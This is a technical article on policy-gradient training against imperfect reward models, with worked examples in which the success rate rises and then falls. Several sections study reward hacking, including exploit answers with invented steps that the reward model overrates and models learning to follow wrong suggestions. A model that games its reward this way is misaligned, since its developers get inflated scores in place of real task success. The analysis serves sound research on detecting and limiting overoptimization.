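# Policy-gradient training on single-step decisions when the reward model is wrong

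## How a policy gradient turns rewards into action probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the action, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Policy-gradient methods adjust these probabilities directly. The policy, $\pi$, gives each available action a probability $\pi(a)$, and the algorithm updates the policy by gradient ascent on the average score. Companies that build language models use such methods after pretraining, usually with scores from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks answers. Those scores only approximate what the developers want, so training can raise the average score while lowering the share of good answers. Whether this happens depends on exactly how the algorithm turns scores into changes in probability.

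### One prompt, one answer, one score

In a single-step decision, also called a contextual bandit, each episode consists of one input, one action and one reward. The action does not affect the next input. In chess, by contrast, each move changes the next position, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of forty moves led to the win.

Training a language model can be treated as a bandit problem in which the complete answer is one action, even though the model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token can also be treated as an action. In the token-level version that Han and Hu (2026) describe in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward is zero until the end-of-answer token, which receives the whole score. The objective is identical to the one for complete answers.

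In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for treating the complete answer as a single action. Only complete answers are scored, so modelling partial answers as states adds work with little benefit. In their experiments with Llama and Pythia models on dialogue and summarization data, treating the full answer as one action preserved performance. A plain policy-gradient algorithm also beat PPO (proximal policy optimization, the more complex token-level method that was then standard) by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. The tasks were short and the models are a few years old, so the result is weak evidence about long tasks.

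Treating a whole answer as one action is easy in practice, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The update therefore multiplies each token's gradient by the same score. A negative score for a failed proof pushes down the probability of its correct steps along with the rest.

Two kinds of training don't fit this single-step setup. The first is training on multi-turn tasks. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the single step as the usual setup but notes that these tasks need a longer horizon. For example, an agent that runs code, reads the error message and tries again has partly created its own next input. The second kind uses process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning separately, so credit can differ within one answer.

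### The REINFORCE update

Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. A softmax policy gives each answer $a$ a real number $z_a$, its logit, and turns logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Only differences between logits matter; adding 5 to all of them leaves the policy as it was. Let $r_P(a)$ be the reward that training uses, and $V_P=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r_P(a)$ its average under the current policy. Gradient ascent needs the derivative of $V_P$ with respect to the policy's parameters. The rewards do not depend on those parameters, and $\nabla\pi(a)=\pi(a)\nabla\log\pi(a)$ by the chain rule, so

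$$\nabla V_P=\sum_a r_P(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r_P(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r_P(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big].$$

The last form is the useful one. No computer can sum over every possible answer to a prompt, but an expectation under $\pi$ only requires sampling answers from the model. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, does just that: sample an answer, score it, and change the parameters by

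$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\big(r_P(a)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(a),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a number called the baseline. The name is officially an acronym, and Lambert suspects that Williams found the name first and the words later. The words do describe the formula, though: a "nonnegative factor" ($\eta$), an "offset reinforcement" ($r_P-b$) and a "characteristic eligibility" ($\nabla\log\pi$).

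The derivation produced no $b$, so subtracting one needs a justification. It takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]=b\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The first equality moves $b$ outside the sum, which is valid only if $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer. More precisely, Han and Hu state that the baseline must be independent of the answer it applies to, given the prompt. The baseline may be random, differ from prompt to prompt, or depend on other answers that the model sampled separately.

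What the baseline buys is less noise. A cheap choice is the running average of all rewards so far, while the choice that makes the theory cleanest is $V_P$ itself. Reward minus $V_P$ is the advantage, $A_P(a)=r_P(a)-V_P$, and it averages to zero under the policy by construction. (Under sampling a baseline can do more than reduce noise: Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show that it can affect which answer training settles on.)

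### What happens to each logit

Suppose now that every answer has its own logit and that these logits are the only parameters, the tabular case. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(a')}{\partial z_a}=\mathbf{1}[a'=a]-\pi(a),$$

where the bracket equals 1 if $a'$ and $a$ are the same answer and 0 otherwise. One sampled update therefore moves the sampled answer's logit by $\eta(1-\pi(a))(r_P(a)-b)$ and the logit of every other answer $o$ by $-\eta\,\pi(o)(r_P(a)-b)$. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that these changes sum to zero.

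Suppose a policy chooses among three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The average reward is 0.48, so the advantages are −0.28, 0.12 and 0.52. With $\eta=1$, the table gives the change in $(z_1,z_2,z_3)$ for each answer the policy might sample.

| Sampled answer | No baseline | Baseline 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reward 0.2) | +0.10, −0.06, −0.04 | −0.14, +0.084, +0.056 |
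| 2 (reward 0.6) | −0.30, +0.42, −0.12 | −0.06, +0.084, −0.024 |
| 3 (reward 1.0) | −0.50, −0.30, +0.80 | −0.26, −0.156, +0.416 |
| Average, weighted by probability | −0.14, +0.036, +0.104 | −0.14, +0.036, +0.104 |

In the first row, a single sample of answer 1 without a baseline raises its probability from 0.50 to about 0.54 because its reward is positive, even though it is the worst of the three answers. With the baseline, the same sample lowers its probability to about 0.45. The bottom row is still the same in both columns because samples of answers 2 and 3 lower $z_1$ more without a baseline.

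The bottom row also follows from a formula. Averaging the update over the policy's own samples, with the advantage in place of $r_P-b$, gives

$$\sum_{a'}\pi(a')A_P(a')\big(\mathbf{1}[a'=a]-\pi(a)\big)=\pi(a)A_P(a)-\pi(a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a')A_P(a')=\pi(a)A_P(a),$$

since advantages average to zero. This is the proof in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), cut down to a single step. For answer 1 it gives 0.5 × (−0.28) = −0.14, as in the table. In the limit of very small learning steps and exact gradients, which theorists call gradient flow, the rule becomes

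$$\frac{dz_a}{dt}=\pi(a)\,A_P(a).$$

The factor $\pi(a)$ makes the logits of rare answers change slowly. If an answer has probability 0.001 and advantage 0.5, its logit rises at 0.0005 per unit of time. At probability 0.5, the same advantage would raise the logit 500 times as fast. The exact gradient also contains this factor, so sampling is not the cause.

The natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade proposed in 2001, removes it. The vanilla gradient measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move; the natural gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change. Technically, it multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, $F=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)^{\top}]$. For a tabular softmax, multiplying $F$ by the list of advantages gives exactly the list of $\pi(a)A_P(a)$, the vanilla gradient, so undoing $F$ leaves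 the advantages themselves (up to a constant shift of all logits, which changes nothing):

$$\frac{dz_a}{dt}=A_P(a),\qquad \pi_{\text{new}}(a)\propto\pi(a)\,e^{\eta A_P(a)}.$$

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves the multi-step version and notes that the update on the right is the multiplicative-weights rule from online learning. In the three-answer example, the logits now change by −0.28, 0.12 and 0.52.

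A rising logit is not quite the same thing as a rising probability, because the softmax compares each logit with the others. Under the natural gradient the two agree: $d\pi(a)/dt=\pi(a)A_P(a)$, so every answer with above-average reward gains probability. Under the vanilla gradient,

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt}=\pi(a)\Big[\pi(a)A_P(a)-\sum_b\pi(b)^2A_P(b)\Big],$$

and a rare answer with a positive advantage can lose probability for a while if a common answer's logit is climbing faster.

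Chung and colleagues write the sample-based estimate of the natural gradient as a change of $\eta(r_P(a)-b)/\pi(a)$ to the sampled answer's logit alone. In the example, sampling answer 3 moves its logit by 0.52/0.2 = 2.6. The drawback of dividing by $\pi(a)$ is that the step grows without limit as $\pi(a)$ approaches zero.

A language model is not a table, of course; its answers share billions of parameters. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go one step towards that. They give each answer a fixed list of features $\phi(a)$ and let its logit be a weighted sum of them. The logit then moves at rate

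$$\pi(a)A_P(a)\,\|\phi(a)\|^2+\sum_{b\neq a}\pi(b)A_P(b)\,\langle\phi(b),\phi(a)\rangle.$$

Rewarding one answer also raises the scores of similar answers, by an amount that depends on how much their features overlap. If the features are orthonormal (no overlap, unit length), this effect disappears and the update reduces to the tabular rule.

### Baselines from a group of answers

Nobody knows $V_P$ for a given prompt, so practical algorithms estimate it. Two widely used ones sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them with one another. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, gives each answer the average reward of the others in its group as a baseline. With $G$ answers,

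$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_P(a_j).$$

An answer's own reward does not enter its own baseline, so the independence condition holds and the update remains correct on average.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The mean includes the answer's own reward, which violates the independence condition but has little effect. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean without dividing, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, gives the RLOO update multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, a constant that can be absorbed into the learning rate.

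Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. RLOO assigns an advantage of 1 to the correct answer and −1/3 to each of the others. Subtracting the group mean from each reward instead gives 0.75 and −0.25, which are three quarters of the RLOO values. Dividing those differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.433, gives 1.73 and −0.58.

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the updates on prompts where nearly all answers receive the same score. For example, a single success among sixteen answers gets an advantage of 3.87. If all the scores are equal, all of these methods give zero advantage and the prompt contributes nothing. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping rule, which limits how strongly one batch of samples can change the policy.

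### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the score comes from a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a model to their choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

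$$P(a\succ a')=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(a')\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either one. When the scores differ by 1, people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88% of the time. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(a_{\text{chosen}})-r(a_{\text{rejected}}))$ over the collected pairs. For each pair, the gradient with respect to this score difference has size $1-\sigma(r(a_{\text{chosen}})-r(a_{\text{rejected}}))$, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect training, while pairs that it ranks wrongly affect it most.

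As Lambert notes, adding a constant to every score leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparing responses to the same prompt cannot determine the reward's zero point for that prompt. A per-prompt baseline makes this harmless because it subtracts whatever constant the fitting left.

A rule-based grader involves no fitting. A program extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with a key, or runs a set of tests on code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though the name makes the scores sound more reliable than they are. Shang and colleagues also count these rewards as imperfect, because mathematics graders usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and no set of tests covers everything a program might do. The outcome reward model falls between the two. It is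 a network that learns from answers labelled correct or incorrect to predict the probability that an answer is correct.

### The KL penalty

Many training runs maximize something other than the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

$$V_P-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

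The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart; $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract the penalty from each sampled answer's reward, giving a score of $r_P(a)-\beta\log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$. If training has raised an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, its score is 0.09 below its reward. If the probability has instead fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, the score is 0.09 above the reward. GRPO normally keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss. In both cases, $V_P$ is the average reward before the penalty.

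### Two rewards

So far, the only reward has been the proxy, $r_P$, which is whatever the reward model or grader returns. The true reward, $r_T$, measures how well an answer achieves the task's purpose. It is often 1 for an answer that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, in which case its average under the policy, $V_T$, is the success rate. The true advantage is $A_T(a)=r_T(a)-V_T$.

Under gradient flow, the average proxy reward $V_P$ cannot fall, because $dV_P/dt=\|\nabla V_P\|^2$ is never negative. With sampled updates, it can fall by chance. The average true reward $V_T$ has no such guarantee, because the update does not use $r_T$. Whether $V_T$ rises or falls depends on how $A_T$ lines up with $A_P$ across the answers whose probabilities are changing. Here, reward hacking means that $V_P$ rises while $V_T$ falls, and overoptimization means that this happens after a period of training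 in which both rose.

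## A three-answer example where success rises and then falls

For a tabular softmax policy, a short calculation gives the exact condition under which training on the proxy lowers the success rate. The derivative of $V_P$ with respect to a logit $z_a$, which came out above as $\pi(a)A_P(a)$, has the same form for any reward, so the derivative of $V_T$ is $\pi(a)A_T(a)$. Multiplying it by the speed at which training moves each logit, and adding up, gives the speed at which $V_T$ changes. Under vanilla gradient flow, logits move at $\pi(a)A_P(a)$, so

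$$\frac{dV_T}{dt}=\sum_a\pi(a)^2A_P(a)A_T(a).$$

Under the natural gradient they move at $A_P(a)$, and one factor of $\pi(a)$ disappears:

$$\frac{dV_T}{dt}=\sum_a\pi(a)A_P(a)A_T(a)=\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r_P,r_T).$$

The sum on the right is the covariance of the two rewards over answers sampled from the current policy. It is positive when answers with above-average proxy reward also tend to have above-average true reward. Replacing $r_T$ by $r_P$ turns the covariance into the variance of the proxy reward, which is the rate at which $V_P$ rises.

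*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that the natural-gradient rule $d\pi(a)/dt=\pi(a)A_P(a)$ is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, with answers as the types in a population and proxy reward as their fitness. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) credits the covariance formula to George Price, who published it in 1970, and to Robertson, who found it independently in 1966 while working on dairy farming. For example, a farmer who breeds from the cows with the highest milk yield also changes every heritable trait that is correlated with yield.

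When true reward is 0 or 1, the covariance has a simpler form. Let $m_S$ be the average proxy reward of the policy's successful answers and $m_F$ that of its failures. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r_P,r_T)=V_T(1-V_T)(m_S-m_F).$$

Under the natural gradient, the success rate rises exactly when the average score of successful answers is higher than the average score of failed ones. Both averages depend on the current policy, so training can reverse their order even though no individual score changes.

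With only two answers, success can't rise and then fall. Let $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_T$ be the first answer's proxy reward and true reward minus the second's. The natural gradient then changes $V_T$ at rate $\pi(1)\pi(2)\Delta_P\Delta_T$, and the vanilla gradient changes it at rate $2\pi(1)^2\pi(2)^2\Delta_P\Delta_T$. Neither rate changes sign during training. Success falls only if the proxy ranks the two answers backwards, and then it falls from the first step.

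### Wrong, correct and exploit

Adding a third answer is enough to make the success rate rise and then fall. In this example, the policy can give a wrong answer with proxy reward 0, a correct answer with proxy reward 0.8, or an exploit with proxy reward 1. The exploit might be a long, confident solution with an invented step that the reward model scores highly. Only the correct answer counts as a success. The initial probabilities of the three answers are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, respectively.

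Because the rewards in a single-step decision never change, repeated natural-gradient updates combine into one exponential, a special case of the multi-step formula in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025). With $t$ as the total of the step sizes,

$$\pi_t(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{t\,r_P(a)}.$$

The three weights are therefore 0.70, $0.25e^{0.8t}$ and $0.05e^{t}$, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities below.

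| $t$ | Wrong | Correct (success rate) | Exploit | $V_P$ | Rate of change of $V_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.25 | +0.138 |
| 2 | 30% | 54% | 16% | 0.59 | +0.113 |
| 4 | 7% | 64% | 29% | 0.80 | +0.001 |
| 5 | 3% | 63% | 34% | 0.84 | −0.027 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 40% | 60% | 0.92 | −0.048 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 8% | 92% | 0.98 | −0.015 |

The correct answer's probability changes at rate $\pi(\text{correct})(0.8-V_P)$. Early on, $V_P$ is below 0.8, and the correct answer and the exploit both gain probability while the wrong answer loses it, which raises $V_P$. Once $V_P$ passes 0.8, the correct answer scores below average, so its advantage is negative and its probability starts to fall. The crossing occurs at $t=\ln 56\approx4.03$, when the success rate peaks at 64.1%.

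The averages $m_S$ and $m_F$ give the same turning point. Every success scores 0.8, so $m_S$ is constant. The failures' average, $m_F$, starts at 0.07 because nearly all failures are plain wrong answers. At the peak, the policy produces four exploits for every wrong answer, which raises $m_F$ to 0.8. By $t\approx13.5$ the success rate has fallen back to its original 25%, while $V_P$ has risen to 0.95. $V_P$ rises smoothly throughout, so a plot of it alone would not show the fall in success.

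If the exploit starts out rarer, success peaks later and higher. With a starting probability of 0.5% instead of 5%, and the difference added to the wrong answer, success rises to 92% at $t\approx6.4$ before it falls. Success still goes to zero eventually, because the ratio of exploits to correct answers grows as $e^{0.2t}$ whatever the starting point, where 0.2 is the gap between their scores. If the reward model gave the correct answer 0.95, the gap would be 0.05 and the ratio would grow a quarter as fast.

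None of this is visible in the starting correlation between the two rewards, which is 0.83. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) in fact defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and this proxy easily qualifies. Yet the policy that maximizes it gives the exploit every time and never succeeds. Correlation under the starting policy mostly reflects how the proxy treats the wrong answer, which makes up 70% of the samples; the exploit makes up 5%. At $t=10$, with the same two reward functions, the correlation is −0.98. (The initial correlation can still support a guarantee if training stays close to the initial policy, which the section on limiting policy movement takes up.)

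### The algorithm can decide the sign

At some policies, success rises under only one of the two gradients, vanilla or natural. For example, if the same three answers have probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, the average proxy reward is 0.78 and the success rate is 0.60. This gives the following contributions to $dV_T/dt$.

| Answer | $A_P$ | $A_T$ | Natural: $\pi A_PA_T$ | Vanilla: $\pi^2A_PA_T$ |
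|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.78 | −0.60 | +0.0468 | +0.0047 |
| Correct | +0.02 | +0.40 | +0.0048 | +0.0029 |
| Exploit | +0.22 | −0.60 | −0.0396 | −0.0119 |
| Total | | | +0.0120 | −0.0043 |

The remaining wrong answer has a very low score, and removing it frees probability for the correct answer. Under the natural gradient, this gain outweighs the exploit's growth. The vanilla gradient multiplies each answer's contribution by its probability once more. This cuts the wrong answer's contribution by a factor of ten, but the exploit's by a factor of only a little over three.

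In this example, success under the vanilla gradient always starts to fall before $V_P$ reaches 0.8. When $V_P$ equals 0.8, the exploit is four times as common as the wrong answer, whatever the starting probabilities were. Substituting that ratio into the vanilla formula gives $-2.4\,\pi(\text{correct})\,\pi(\text{wrong})^2$ as the rate of change of success, which is negative, so success is already falling.

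The natural gradient is not safer in general. At the original starting point, the vanilla gradient raises the correct answer's logit at a rate of 0.1375 and the exploit's at only 0.0375, because the exploit is rare, so the correct answer pulls further ahead. The natural gradient raises them at 0.55 and 0.75, so the exploit gains on the correct answer from the first step. The vanilla gradient's extra factor of $\pi(a)$ holds the exploit back while it is rare and helps it once it is common.

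Designers of learning algorithms usually treat that factor as a defect. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, tested it on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the other. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The vanilla gradient adapted slowly after the switch, because tails had become improbable and its logit barely moved. Adding a third action that always lost made the shortfall against the best fixed choice grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge, the multiplicative-weights rule that matches the natural gradient here, kept it constant. Hennes and colleagues accordingly removed the factor from their own algorithm. With an accurate reward that is a clear gain. With a faulty one, faster discovery of rare high-scoring answers includes faster discovery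 of exploits. (The slowness has its own cost, since a vanilla-gradient policy can stall for a long time near a middling answer, as a later section explains.)

Neither rate formula applies directly to a language model, whose answers share parameters. A more general identity does. For any update at all, by any algorithm,

$$V_T^{\text{new}}-V_T^{\text{old}}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)},\,r_T(a)\right),$$

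because the probability ratio averages to 1 under the old policy. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive this for any fixed property of an answer, true reward being one example, and recognize it as Price's equation. They then tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, which they trained with a group-relative policy gradient on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested option, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Across conditions the suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time. Every run had 100 updates, and the team repeated each condition with three random seeds.

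They tracked how much wrong suggestions influenced the models' answers to 512 separate test questions. The sum of the covariances over training closely matched the measured change in this influence. In the runs where suggestions had been right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The reward was accurate for every training answer and did not depend directly on suggestions, but following them had been correlated with answering correctly.

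In the three-answer case, the two reward functions and the current policy are enough to predict the next change in success. Soubki and colleagues need the policy after the update to compute their probability ratios, so their covariance accounts for a change that has already happened. It can be used to monitor training, but they tested it on one very small model.

### Five answers, two proxies

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) gives a second worked example with the same rise and fall. This example has five possible outputs, a true reward that can take intermediate values, and two proxies.

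| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi varies the policy along the family $\pi_0(a)e^{\lambda r_P(a)}$, normalized to sum to 1, with $\lambda$ running from 0 to 20. He introduces this family as the best trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence from the starting policy. It is also exactly the natural-gradient path, with $\lambda$ in place of $t$, so the covariance condition applies to it.

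Proxy A overrates the rare outputs d and e. Its covariance with the true reward under the starting policy is +0.103, so average true reward at first rises, from 0.3085 to about 0.666 near $\lambda=6$, before dropping to 0.398 at $\lambda=20$. Proxy B's large error is on output a, which is worthless and already makes up half of the samples. Its initial covariance is −0.028, and true reward falls from the start, to about 0.095 at $\lambda=20$. Proxy B is more accurate than proxy A on b, c, d and e, but its one large error lowers true reward immediately because the policy produces a so often.

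The illustration also includes best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. As $n$ grows, true reward under proxy A reaches about 0.680 and then falls towards 0.100, the value of output e. A third method can move the policy only a limited distance along one fixed direction. It ends at 0.603 under proxy A and 0.042 under proxy B, so restricting the policy's movement protects against distant errors but not near ones. All these figures are calculated exactly from five invented outputs. They show what can happen, but not how often real reward models resemble A or B.

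The success rate can also fall and then rise. Suppose a common successful answer has proxy reward 0, a failing answer has 0.5 and a rare successful answer has 1, with starting probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 respectively. Under the natural gradient, the success rate first drops from 65% to 50% as the failing answer displaces the common successful one, and then climbs towards 100%. A developer who stopped training at the first decline would miss the later rise.

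*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. Average reward is a linear function of the action probabilities, and the possible policies form a region with flat sides, which is a triangle when there are three answers. Moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest may also raise the true reward until the path hits a side. The path must then follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

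In the three-answer example, if steps are measured in the probabilities themselves, the steepest direction changes the probabilities of the wrong answer, the correct answer and the exploit in the proportions −0.6, +0.2 and +0.4. Starting from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the wrong answer's probability reaches zero when the correct answer is at 48% and the exploit at 52%. After that, the proxy can rise only by moving probability from the correct answer to the exploit. A softmax policy keeps every probability above zero, so its path bends gradually where this one has a corner. Success peaks here at 48%, compared with 64% under the natural gradient, because the two methods measure steps differently.

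### Hackable proxies

The standard formal definition of a risky proxy leaves the path out altogether. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$V_P(\pi)<V_P(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad V_T(\pi)>V_T(\pi').$$

The policies at $t=4$ and $t=10$ in the first table are such a pair. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising average proxy reward cannot lower average true reward.

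Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because a plan that cleans more of the counted rooms can lose at most the kitchen, so the true reward can't fall. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic and kitchen 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise, scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.8 on the true reward.

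Their main theorem generalizes the point to any set of policies that includes all small variations of some policy. On such a set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies with nearly maximal proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, because those sets still contain small variations. A language model's softmax policy varies continuously, so almost any imperfect proxy reward for it is hackable in this sense.

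Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in that theorem, which fails when all the policies lie on a single line. In that case, every non-constant proxy either preserves the true ranking or is hackable. Policies over two answers always lie on a line, which fits the earlier finding that a two-answer proxy is either right or backwards.

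The definition doesn't predict what a training run will do. Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about the path optimization takes, because deep reinforcement learning is hard to predict, and they note that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". But if $V_T$ falls while $V_P$ rises during training, the pair must be hackable, because the policies before and after that change satisfy the definition.

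Suppose we change the three-answer example so that the correct answer has proxy reward 1, an incorrect near miss has 0.8, and the wrong answer still has 0. This pair is still hackable, because a policy that always gives the near miss has a higher $V_P$ than one that splits evenly between correct and wrong answers (0.8 against 0.5) but a lower success rate (0 against 0.5). However, the natural gradient never lowers the success rate, because the correct answer has the highest score and so its advantage can't be negative. The same holds for any proxy that scores every success above every failure.

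The vanilla gradient lacks even this guarantee. When the wrong answer has probability 0.2, the near miss 0.7 and the correct answer 0.1, the success rate falls at a rate of 0.0012. The near miss is so common that its logit rises faster than the correct answer's, even though its score is lower. Whether a hackable proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting probabilities and the algorithm, neither of which is part of the definition.

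### Imitating the answers that score well

The covariance also governs a popular alternative to policy gradients: sample many answers, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this procedure under several names, including rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. If $r_P(a)$ is the chance that the filter keeps answer $a$, perfect imitation of the kept answers gives the policy $\pi(a)r_P(a)/V_P$. For a single-step decision, subtracting the old average true reward from the new one leaves

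$$V_T^{\text{new}}-V_T^{\text{old}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r_P,r_T)}{V_P}.$$

This covers a complete round of training, however large the change in the policy. When the filter keeps exactly the true successes, the covariance is a variance and the round can't reduce the success rate. Russo states the result for an imperfect filter as a comparison with that ideal case:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the proxy filter}}{\text{gain with the true filter}}=\frac{\sigma_P/V_P}{\sigma_T/V_T}\times\mathrm{Corr}_\pi(r_P,r_T),$$

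where $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_T$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the current policy. The first factor measures how sharply each filter discriminates between answers relative to its average acceptance rate, and the second how well the two agree. A proxy filter can therefore beat the true one in a single round if it discriminates more sharply, but only a negative correlation can make it do harm.

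In the original three-answer example, one round of imitation raises the success rate from 25% to 80%. The filter removes every wrong answer but keeps 80% of the correct ones and all the exploits. The gain of 55 points is 73% of the 75 points a perfect filter would gain, which matches the formula's result of 0.89 times the correlation of 0.83. In a second round, there are no wrong answers left, so the filter removes only correct ones. The share of exploits rises and success drops to 76%. A third round lowers it to 72%.

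Russo also proves that the first gradient step on the imitation loss points in the same direction as REINFORCE, so whether training on a batch of kept answers helps can depend on how long it continues. At probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, a single small step in the tabular case follows the vanilla gradient and lowers success. Training on the same batch until the policy matches the kept answers raises success from 60% to 61.5%.

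A final example from Russo uses a filter that developers often choose deliberately, a high threshold on a numerical score. A policy picks at random among 100 slot-machine arms with payoffs between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but tend to pay either very little or nearly the maximum, and one reliably pays around 0.9. Keeping only the plays above a fairly high threshold works better than keeping plays in proportion to their payoff, because the reliable arm nearly always passes and the others often fail. With the threshold close to 1, the erratic arms pass more often than the reliable one. The correlation between an arm's pass rate and its average payoff is then negative, and imitating the plays that pass lowers the policy's average payoff.

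## What a baseline can and cannot correct

With exact gradients, as in most of the examples so far, the baseline makes no difference. Real training samples a few answers at a time, so two runs with the same rewards and starting policy can end in different places, and the choice of baseline affects where. Chung and colleagues showed this on problems small enough to plot, in which the reward is accurate and sampling is the only source of error.

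### Equal variance, different outcomes

The first example from Chung and colleagues has three actions, or arms, which pay 1, 0.7 and 0. Training uses the sampled natural gradient with a step size of 0.025 and starts from logits of 0, 3 and 5, so the best arm starts with a probability of 0.6% and the worst with 88%. The usual reason for subtracting a baseline is to reduce noise, so they computed the baseline $b^*$ that minimizes the variance of the update. The variance is quadratic in the baseline, so $b^*+\tfrac12$ and $b^*-\tfrac12$ give equally noisy updates.

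All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended on the best arm. Some runs with the lower baseline, and some with $b^*$, settled on the arm with reward 0.7. With the average reward as the baseline, every run reached the best arm, but slowly. The effect of the baseline depends on the starting policy. From a uniform policy, $b^*$ and the average reward both worked well, and only the low baseline still failed in some runs.

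A second example has two arms, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a fixed baseline of −1. Chung and colleagues ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the zero-reward arm in 5% of trials at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

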